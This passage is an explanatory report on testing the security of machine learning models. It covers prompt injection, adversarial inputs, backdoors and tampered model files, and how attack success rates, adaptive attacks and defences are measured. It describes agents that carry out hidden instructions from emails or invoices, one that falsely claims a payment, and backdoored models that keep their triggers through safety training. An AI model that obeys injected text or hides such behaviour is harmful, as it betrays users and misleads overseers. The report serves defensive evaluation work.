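# Measuring the Security of Machine Learning Models: Prompt Injection, Adversarial Inputs, Backdoors and Malware

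## What the attacks are and what a test score means

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Security testing measures how easily somebody can deliberately make the model misbehave, while accuracy testing measures how often it makes mistakes without interference. A camera system that misreads only one road sign in a hundred in heavy rain may still be easy to fool by putting stickers on a sign.

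Four kinds of attack matter when judging a model's security: instructions hidden in what the model reads, inputs altered to make it err, backdoors planted during training, and malware or tampering in the model's files. A standard reference for the vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the model's life, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. The two main stages are training, when the weights are set, and deployment, when people use the finished model. The taxonomy does not treat distribution, when a model passes from its maker to its users, as a separate stage, and it lists attacks there under supply chain. It also covers training data extraction and model copying, which are separate subjects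 with their own tests.

### The four attacks

Prompt injection is an attack on language models. A language model learns from text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a chatbot writes its answers by predicting one token after another. An agent is software that connects such a model to other programs. The model's output can include a request, known as a tool call, to search a mailbox, run a command or send a payment. The software carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model.

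Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it sits in content that the model reads, such as an email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a real message that the security company Barracuda analysed. The message carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The hidden text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add a fake priority action to its summary, asking the reader to change a vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was, so the case shows that such emails exist but not how common they are.

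Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email in the same stream of tokens, and predicts what comes next. In a database, a programmer can pass commands and data separately, so that the data never runs as a command. This largely fixed an older attack, SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection. The centre advises treating it as a risk that remains after every defence. If he is right, the useful thing to measure about a model is how often injection works.

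An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. NIST calls this attack evasion. In the best-known demonstration, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, which caused a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to misread them. The attacker only has to control what the camera sees and doesn't need access to the model's training. Much of the research uses mathematical search to find changes too slight for a person to notice, but real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring. A test that used only invisible, optimised noise would not have included these examples.

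A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, a chatbot with a backdoor might refuse dangerous requests unless the message contains a certain phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the model, which means corrupting its training data. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so the classifier learned to associate the patch with the label they had chosen. Backdoors are unusual because the attacker must act twice, first to plant the behaviour and later to present the trigger. The trigger must also be rare in normal use, or someone would set it off by accident.

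The last attack targets the files in which models are distributed. Some file formats can hold program code along with the weights. Opening such a file runs the code on the user's computer before the model is used, and the model itself may work perfectly. An attacker can also alter the weights between maker and user without adding any code. Model integrity means that the files are the ones the maker released, unaltered and free of malicious code. NIST's taxonomy covers this only briefly, mentioning suppliers who add malicious code to models and leaving conventional attacks on computers to conventional cybersecurity.

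| Attack | When the attacker acts | When the harm appears | Place in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Use | Use | Deployment stage, generative AI |
| Adversarial perturbation | Use | Use | Deployment stage, evasion |
| Backdoor | Training, or distribution of a doctored model | Use, once the trigger appears | Training stage, poisoning; also supply chain |
| Malware or tampering in files | Distribution | Opening the file, or later use | Supply chain in part; ordinary malware is out of scope |

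### Jailbreaking is a different test

Many people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model break its own rules, for instance by getting it to give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim.

Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection after SQL injection, has objected for years to people confusing it with jailbreaking, including in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). His post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* explains that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection, because they think a chatbot that recites a recipe for napalm embarrasses its vendor, not them. These developers may be building an assistant that reads strangers'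 emails, which exposes it to prompt injection.

Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection this way. Two widely used catalogues of security risks, OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. NIST's definitions also overlap, so one message can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection. NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose, getting round restrictions on what the model may produce, and a direct prompt injection by its method, adding text that overrides the application designer's instructions.

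A reader can therefore learn very little about a test from its label. A product that promises "prompt injection protection" may have been tested only against jailbreaks. The reader needs to find out whether the attack text was written by the user or by an outsider whose document the model read.

### Attack success rate

Most results for these attacks are given as an attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a tester hides instructions in 20 emails and runs an assistant on each email ten times, for a total of 200 attempts. If the assistant carries out the hidden instructions in 14 of them, the attack success rate is 14/200, or 7%.

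The same 14 successes can give quite different figures if the tester counts scenarios (here, emails) instead. If all 14 came from two of the emails, the attacker got through in 2 scenarios out of 20, or 10%; if each came from a different email, it was 14 out of 20, or 70%. All of these are attack success rates, so a percentage without its denominator is close to useless, particularly since a real attacker can usually try more than once.

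Testers also have to define success. With the invoice email, they could count a success whenever the fake action appears in the summary, or only when an employee acts on it. The stricter rule normally gives a lower success rate for the same model on the same emails.

A low attack success rate is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. A rate of 0% means only that the attacks in the test failed, and someone who adapts the attack to the model may do better. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no mathematical proof of security, whereas some cryptography has one under stated conditions. They warn that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.

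### A model that refuses everything scores perfectly

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it also won't do ordinary tasks such as summarising an inbox. The rate should therefore be reported with benign utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks that the model completes when no attack is present.

Say assistant A completes 90 of 100 ordinary email tasks and has an attack success rate of 7% of attempts, while assistant B completes 40 and has a rate of 2%. Neither is better overall, because B resists more attacks but does less than half the work. An assistant C with 90 tasks and 2% would be better than both, since it would match or beat each of them on both measures. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing new defences this way, by measuring the competing properties together and plotting them against each other. The plot helps rule out options that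 are worse than another on one measure and no better on the rest. It can't settle the choice between A and B, which depends on what a hijacked assistant could do in the office that uses it.

The same problem exists outside language models. Stickers can't change the output of a classifier that labels every picture "stop sign", and a scanner that flags every file as malicious misses no malware, but neither is useful. Real defences have milder versions of this problem. For example, adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. The resulting classifier is harder to fool but usually loses some accuracy on clean inputs.

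Some poisoning attacks are meant to ruin a model's performance altogether, and routine accuracy checks usually catch them. A backdoor attack is designed to keep accuracy high on those checks, because a visible drop would reveal the backdoor. A model needs to do well on ordinary tasks to be worth using, but doing well on them is no evidence that it lacks a hidden trigger.

### The bare model and the product around it

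A score can describe the model alone or the product a company has built around it. The product adds safeguards, which are protections outside the model, such as a classifier that inspects inputs or a rule that blocks certain actions. Barracuda's advice on malicious emails consists largely of safeguards: stripping hidden text before it reaches the AI system, checking the output, and having a person approve payments and vendor changes.

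In the earlier example, 14 of 200 attempts succeeded. If each success was a request to change a vendor's payment details, and a person who must approve every such change rejects all 14, the attacker's success rate is zero against the product but still 7% against the bare model. A second company that buys the same model and skips the approval step gets the 7% rate. A developer choosing a model to build on therefore needs the rate for the bare model, while a customer buying a finished assistant needs the rate for the product.

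Test results are also more meaningful for some safeguards than for others. David C has most confidence in fixed limits that do not depend on a language model, since an email cannot trick a system into making a payment if the system has no ability to make payments. For agents, he measures the worst case by the damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Filters that look for known attack phrases are much less reliable, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A product can score very well against a fixed list of attacks simply because its filter recognises the attacks on that list.

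Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the filter gives the failure rate of the whole product only if the two fail independently. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed against the model and the filter misses 10%. The product lets through 1% of attempts if the failures are independent, but 10% if the filter misses exactly the attempts that succeed against the model. Vassilev and colleagues caution that detectors built on language models may fail on the same attempts as the models they monitor. Only a test of the whole product can show where the true rate falls between 1% and 10%.

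### Why each attack needs its own measurement

Resistance to one of the four attacks is poor evidence of resistance to another, because attackers deliver them by different routes. To send a prompt injection by email, an attacker needs an email address. Planting a backdoor requires access to the training data or the model itself, and planting malware requires access to the model file somewhere between the maker's server and the user's disk. A defence on one route mostly leaves the others open. For example, training a model to distrust instructions in emails won't stop malicious code that runs when someone opens the model file.

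The work that Vassilev and colleagues review includes some direct evidence for this. Researchers have found backdoors that persist after additional safety training, so a model can behave better in every visible way after that training and still carry its trigger. Ordinary vulnerability scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but finding a backdoor in the weights requires other methods. Results can fail to carry over even within a single kind of attack. Two techniques for cleaning poisoned training data worked on image classifiers but were ineffective on malware classifiers when the attacker left the labels of the poisoned samples unchanged.

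The units differ as well. Prompt injection tests count the attempts or scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. Perturbation tests usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. A backdoor test may measure how reliably a trigger works, or how well a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones. Malware tests usually measure the scanner rather than the model, reporting the share of malicious files it catches and the share of clean files it wrongly flags (the false positive rate).

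## Designing the test: the attacker, the number of attempts and the sample

An attack success rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Before the test, the tester has to decide who the attacker is, whether the attacks stay fixed or adapt to the model, how many attempts the attacker gets, what counts as a success, and how many scenarios to run. Each decision can change the result by tens of percentage points.

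### The attacker's goal, knowledge and access

A threat model states what attackers want, what they know, what they control and what resources they have. The attacker's goal alone can make a large difference to the success rate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tested agents running an October 2024 version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public test bed from ETH Zurich in which an agent does simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. In each scenario, the agent comes across data containing a malicious instruction while working on an ordinary request. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) gives an average success rate of 57% over five malicious goals, but the rates for individual goals varied widely. The potential harm also varied widely, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing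 out the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was easy and could do serious harm. An average is useful for comparing models, but anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs the rate for each goal.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change in the input would change the output. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and see either the model's probabilities for each possible output or just the final text. White-box access is realistic for any model whose weights are free to download. Someone who sends a malicious email to another person's assistant usually has the least access, and may never see a reply.

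The tester must also decide whether the attacker knows how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker does and also has plenty of computing power, because they want to find out whether a defence works at all, not how much trouble it causes. Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers know the design, since designs leak. Nasr and colleagues' results for a defence called MELON suggest how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. On Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B, an automated attack got past it in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge.

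A weaker attacker can still be the right choice. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors they broke may still stop unsophisticated attacks, and a company worried about mass phishing may mostly face those. The threat model should be explicit, so that readers can check it against a real product. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out its threat model in full: the attacker can add text to the data that an agent reads, knows the defence and can query the agent repeatedly, but cannot change the developer's instructions, the user's request, the weights or the surrounding software.

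### Static test sets and adaptive attackers

A static test set is a fixed collection of attacks that the tester applies unchanged to every model. It takes few resources to run, anyone can rerun it, and a difference between two models' results cannot come from differences in the attacks they faced. Its weakness is that developers can train on the same or similar attacks, while real attackers can try different ones.

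He et al. point out that the term "adaptive attacker" has two meanings. Machine learning researchers often use it for an attacker who knows the defence, and security specialists for one who refines an attack by interacting with the target. Anyone who writes about "adaptive attacks" should say which meaning they intend.

Nasr and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against relying on static sets. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a separate detector around the model, and some relied on a hidden check. For each defence the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They had four kinds to choose from:

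- gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations to pick better wording
- reinforcement learning, which rewards an attacking model for getting closer to success
- a search in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts
- a contest with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes

Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with the new ones. Against two jailbreak defences, the new attacks succeeded in 98% of cases for RPO and 100% for Circuit Breakers. The table shows some of the AgentDojo results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the search could query the agent up to 800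 times per scenario.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success rate, fixed attack | Success rate, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks off untrusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
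| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard was the most effective defence here, but it also reduced the agent's ordinary work by nearly half. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini may be more worrying for anyone who reads benchmark tables. Without any added defence, it resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these results to rank defences, because they mostly followed each defence's original test. The search in the table could adapt, but it also had up to 800 attempts while the template had one, so repetition alone might account for part of the gap.

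*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of learning between them. Its benchmark sets one language model to attack another in 21 scenarios. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees how the defender responded to each earlier attempt, while the defender starts every round afresh. A side experiment on three scenarios removed the attacker's record of earlier attempts but still allowed it 15 tries. The attacker succeeded in 0 of 36 contests without the record and 13 of 36 with it. The experiment is small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance and suggests that learning from failure matters a great deal.

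CAISI's tests support the same conclusion. Its staff and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against the Claude model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. Because these tasks were held back, the increase can't be explained by the attackers merely tuning their wording to the test. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments.

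A static set can also make a model look safer than it is if its attacks come from tests on other models, especially weaker ones. Jain and colleagues replayed the attack sequences from 62 successful contests. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against other models. Sequences that had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the stronger model, worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

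A drawback of adaptive testing is that the result depends on the attacker's skill. In 2020, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defences for image classifiers whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Language models may be even harder to test automatically. On 29 scenarios where Nasr and colleagues could compare their automated search with human contestants, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all 29. This is partly because many people worked on each scenario, while the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. Competitions such as the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with several AI developers provide many human attackers, but few testers can afford to run one.

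A static set of attacks is enough to check that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability, or to make a first comparison between models. A claim that a model is secure against people actively trying to break it needs an adaptive test.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Many tests count one attempt per scenario. This suits attacks that can happen only once or that expose the attacker if they fail. But sending another email takes almost no effort, so for an email assistant the more useful figure is success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts on a scenario succeeds.

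If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the formula is short. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

success within k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The launch figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show how far this can be from the truth. The security company Gray Swan tested the model with attacks from a large public contest that had worked on several models. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Anthropic's chart, which shows a success rate of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at 100. The formula predicts 38% at ten and 99% at 100. Attack success rates for the other models in the chart are also lower than the formula predicts.

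| Model | 1 attempt | 10, by formula | 10, reported | 100, by formula | 100, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | over 99% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | over 99% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99% | 87.8% |

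The most likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. The assistant in the earlier example carried out hidden instructions in 14 of 200 attempts, or 7%, spread over 20 emails. If each email had a 7% chance of working, an attacker with ten attempts per email would succeed on about 52% of them. If instead two emails worked 70% of the time and the other 18 never did, the average would still be 7%, but ten attempts would succeed on only 10% of the emails, because repeated attempts on the 18 would always fail. For a given average, any spread in difficulty lowers success within k below the formula's value. With Opus 4.5, fewer than 1% of scenarios should have survived 100 attempts if all were equally hard, but 37% did. Similar attacks also tend to fail together, which lowers success within k further.

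*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models jailbreaking by giving each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that can put most requests near 0 and a few near 1. It is a better basis for extrapolation than a single p for all requests, but running the k attempts is better still when the tester can do so.

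The error can be large. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so at least one of the goals must have been much harder to achieve than the average suggests. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on coding tasks with an attacker that refined its attacks, and the success rate rose from 0.3% at one attempt to 10.0% within 200. The formula would have given 45%, which is 4.5 times too high, but a reader who saw only the 0.3% would have underestimated the risk over 200 attempts by a factor of about 30.

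The main result of Jain and colleagues is that attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had more rounds. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack and defend in every combination, for 945 contests. Depending on the defender, the success rate was between 0% and 1% in the first round and between 7.9% and 16.8% within 15 rounds. (The 15-round figures come from the full text. The earlier abstract, published with ICML, a machine learning conference, gives 8.3% to 19.0%.) The rate was still climbing at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computing costs, so these figures are not upper limits.

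Success also depends on whether the target remembers earlier attempts. In another of their experiments, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests against a defender that started afresh each time and 17 of 54 against one that could see the earlier conversation. An assistant that handles each email separately is more like the first defender, and a chatbot in one long conversation is more like the second.

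### How the tester judges success

The most reliable check is usually mechanical. In AgentDojo, a program checks whether the agent carried out the malicious task, such as sending an email. Jain and colleagues wrote such a rule for each scenario. In one, the attacker succeeds if a certain vendor gets a score of at least 70. But their rules sometimes missed a secret that the defender revealed while refusing to reveal it, and sometimes counted an attack as successful when the defender approved code it had already repaired.

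When no rule is available, testers often have another language model grade the output. This scales well, but an attack can fool the grader too. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand because they found that automated attackers learned to earn high scores without achieving anything, in one case by repeating a phrase many times. It is safer for a grader to report false successes than to miss real ones. For its browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a grader that sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened but missed almost none of the real ones, which makes the model look slightly worse than it is.

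The tester should also record whether the model completed the user's own task. He et al. measure this as utility under attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed when an attack is present. They also found that defensive training can lower benign utility, the share completed when there is no attack. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training on injection attacks and between 15% and 30% afterwards, depending on the method.

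The success rate also depends on which attacks are counted in the denominator. In the browser test, Anthropic counted only the attacks each model actually encountered, since a model that takes a different route through a website may never open the page with the attack on it. This is sensible, but the result can't be compared directly with a rate over all attacks. The choice of denominator matters even more in Nasr and colleagues' contest. On one challenge with GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded against Prompt Sandwiching, so the defence looks excellent when measured per submission, even though a determined group of attackers got past it.

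Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing attack success rates that measure different things. Published rates often come from tests with different goals, attackers, numbers of attempts or rules for success, so a reader should check that all four match before comparing two rates.

### How many scenarios

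Small tests give wide margins of error. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, which tests whether the defender protects a password, the attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 9 of 15 contests, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini in 1 of 15 each. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 36% to 80% for Opus and from 1% to 30% for the other two. The researchers then ran 60 new contests per model, and the attackers won 30 against Opus, 6 against GPT-5.4 and 3 against Gemini, which confirmed that Opus was weaker in this scenario.

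In another scenario, which involved forged authority, the order reversed, with 26 of 60 for Gemini, 1 for GPT-5.4 and none for Opus. Over all 21 scenarios, the rates were 7.9% for Opus and 9.5% for GPT-5.4, a difference that chance could easily produce. Which of the two looks safer depends heavily on the scenarios the tester includes.

Extra attempts on the same scenarios can't replace extra scenarios. Running 20 attack emails ten times each gives 200 attempts, but if an email that works once tends to work again, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 200. The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume independent attempts, so they will make the result look more precise than it is.

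When a test has few scenarios, the result of a single one can noticeably change the success rate. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 within 200 attempts appeared to rise from 85.7% to 92.9% when safeguards were switched on. All the 200-attempt figures in that test are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 scenarios. If so, attacks succeeded in only one more scenario with safeguards than without them.

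### What zero successes prove

An attack's true success rate can be above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. If the true rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the success rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts with no successes.

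In 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short set of rules against following instructions in emails. By June, 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and none had succeeded (Willison, 2026). By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05% per attempt. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

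The bound also requires 6,000 independent attempts under the same conditions, and the challenge didn't provide them. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) covers the first 4,000 emails. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Around the 500th email, the assistant wrote a note in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise, so it processed later emails with that warning already in memory. After a few hundred attacks it began skipping emails as obvious injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Most of the attacks he saw were one-shot attempts, and he thinks a patient attacker with 20 back-and-forth emails would be more dangerous.

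If each of the 2,000 people counts as one independent attempt, the bound triples to 0.15%. If the 6,000 emails contained only, say, 50 distinct ideas, it would be 6%. These bounds apply only to one assistant guarding one secret. The challenge is decent evidence that casual attacks on a setup like this one rarely work, whereas they worked much more often on earlier models. Willison, who was surprised by the result, still wouldn't deploy a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

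### Counting distinct attacks

The number of attacks tested, which developers and security companies like to cite, can mislead because thousands of attacks may be rewordings of a few. To see how this affects a defence, He et al. ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model to resist each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. In the worst case for each copy, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and on 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

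The larger collection did worse in three of the four combinations of model and training method, but the other differences were only one or two tasks out of 40, so most of the evidence comes from that one comparison. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The experiment shows that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't necessarily improve a defence, though it doesn't prove that more attacks make one worse.

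He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few strategies. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these dealt with wording, and RL-Hammer's makers had already noticed that it got around them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To check, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, grouped the descriptions into basic strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. As RL-Hammer's collection grew, its score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's score also stopped improving early. A tool the researchers built to reward new strategies reached about 0.60. A language model did the scoring, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain.

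Duplicates distort a test as easily as they distort training. A test might contain 1,000 attacks, with 910 versions of one trick and ten versions each of nine others. A model that resists only the first trick would have an attack success rate of 9%, even though nine of the ten tricks work on it. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore recommends reporting coverage of techniques alongside the success rate, and itself reports the share of techniques that succeeded at least once, which would be 90% in this example.

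The first step in counting distinct attacks is to remove exact copies. Jain and colleagues counted identical successful inputs once, and found that three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, though with three times as many contests. A rule like theirs still counts two rewordings of the same trick as two attacks. Grouping attacks by how they work takes more judgement, and two testers may group them differently, so a count of distinct techniques should come with a list of them.

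## Measuring resistance to prompt injection

A prompt injection test needs an ordinary task, a place where the attacker's text enters, an action the attacker wants, and a check on whether the action happened. AgentDojo, the simulated workplace behind several results in the previous section, has all four parts, and many later tests build on it or are compared with it.

### Building a test

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a banking case that shows how the parts fit together. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has tools to read files, look up past payments and send money in a simulated bank. AgentDojo marks slots where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or, here, the text of the bill. The tester fills the slot with text meant to make the agent send money to the attacker's account. When the agent has finished, one program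 checks whether it made that payment, and another checks whether it did what the user asked.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains why the check inspects the simulated bank and not the agent's reply. An agent can claim to have made a payment when it hasn't, and a check on the reply would count that as a successful attack. AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task as an ordinary request to test whether it can do the task, since an agent unable to send money would otherwise look secure.

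Each pairing of an ordinary task with a malicious one is a test case. *AgentDojo* (2024) originally had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases. The version that Hofer and colleagues describe has over 900 test cases, so a result should name the version used. Because the checks are programs, a tester can apply them identically to many models, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did with 13.

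### Utility with and without an attack

AgentDojo reports benign utility, utility under attack, and the attack success rate, here the share of test cases in which the agent carried out the malicious task. Utility under attack is included because an injection can do damage without achieving the attacker's goal. If the hidden text confuses the agent so much that it pays no one, the attacker gets no money but the user's bill is still unpaid. In Ma and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini completed 67% of ordinary tasks without an attack and 42% with AgentDojo's standard injection present.

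An agent can complete the user's task and also carry out an attacker's instructions, so high utility under attack doesn't mean that the agent is safe. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs, yet a judge found it compromised in 26% of them. It often treated the injected instructions as a necessary step and carried them out while completing the task, so a user who looked only at the finished work would have seen nothing wrong.

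Benign utility matters most when the tester adds a defence. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a filter that removes text it classifies as an injection before the agent reads it, on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without the filter, the standard injection succeeded in fewer than 10% of test cases, and PIGuard cut that to zero. It also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of about 20 of the 57 ordinary tasks. The protection mostly worked against the standard injection template. When an automated attacker rewrote the injections, they succeeded in 8.2% of cases despite the filter, more often than the standard injection had without it.

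In the banking case, for example, PIGuard classified the standard injection as instructions and deleted almost all of it. The rewritten version looked like part of the invoice and contained no sentence that read as an instruction, so the filter let it through and the agent paid the attacker. The filter also removed harmless text that agents needed for their ordinary tasks.

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard and DataFilter remove suspicious text. Progent restricts which tool calls the agent may make, while CaMeL and ROPE restrict where the information in a tool call may come from.

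| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success, standard injection | Attack success, rewritten injections | Utility under rewritten attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 41.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 34.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 45.8% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 45.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 49.6% |

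With only the first column of attack results, PIGuard and CaMeL would look equally good. With both but no utility figures, CaMeL would be the obvious choice, although it completes fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. ROPE has the best balance here, but some of the researchers who wrote *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome. (The rewritten injections sometimes do worse than the standard one because the attacking program had to produce something new and couldn't fall back on the template.)

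Utility figures from one set of tasks may not hold for another. Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's benign utility by 3.5 points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, benign utility fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. A company that chose Progent for its AgentDojo score could get an agent that fails most of its tasks.

The attack success rate also depends on the mix of ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they left to outside content. With no defence, the standard injection succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43% of cases where the request specified everything, 64% where the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 88% where the user told the agent to follow whatever a document or web page said. Only 24 of the 389 cases were of the last kind, so users who often give such open-ended instructions should expect a higher rate than the published average.

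### The Gray Swan competition

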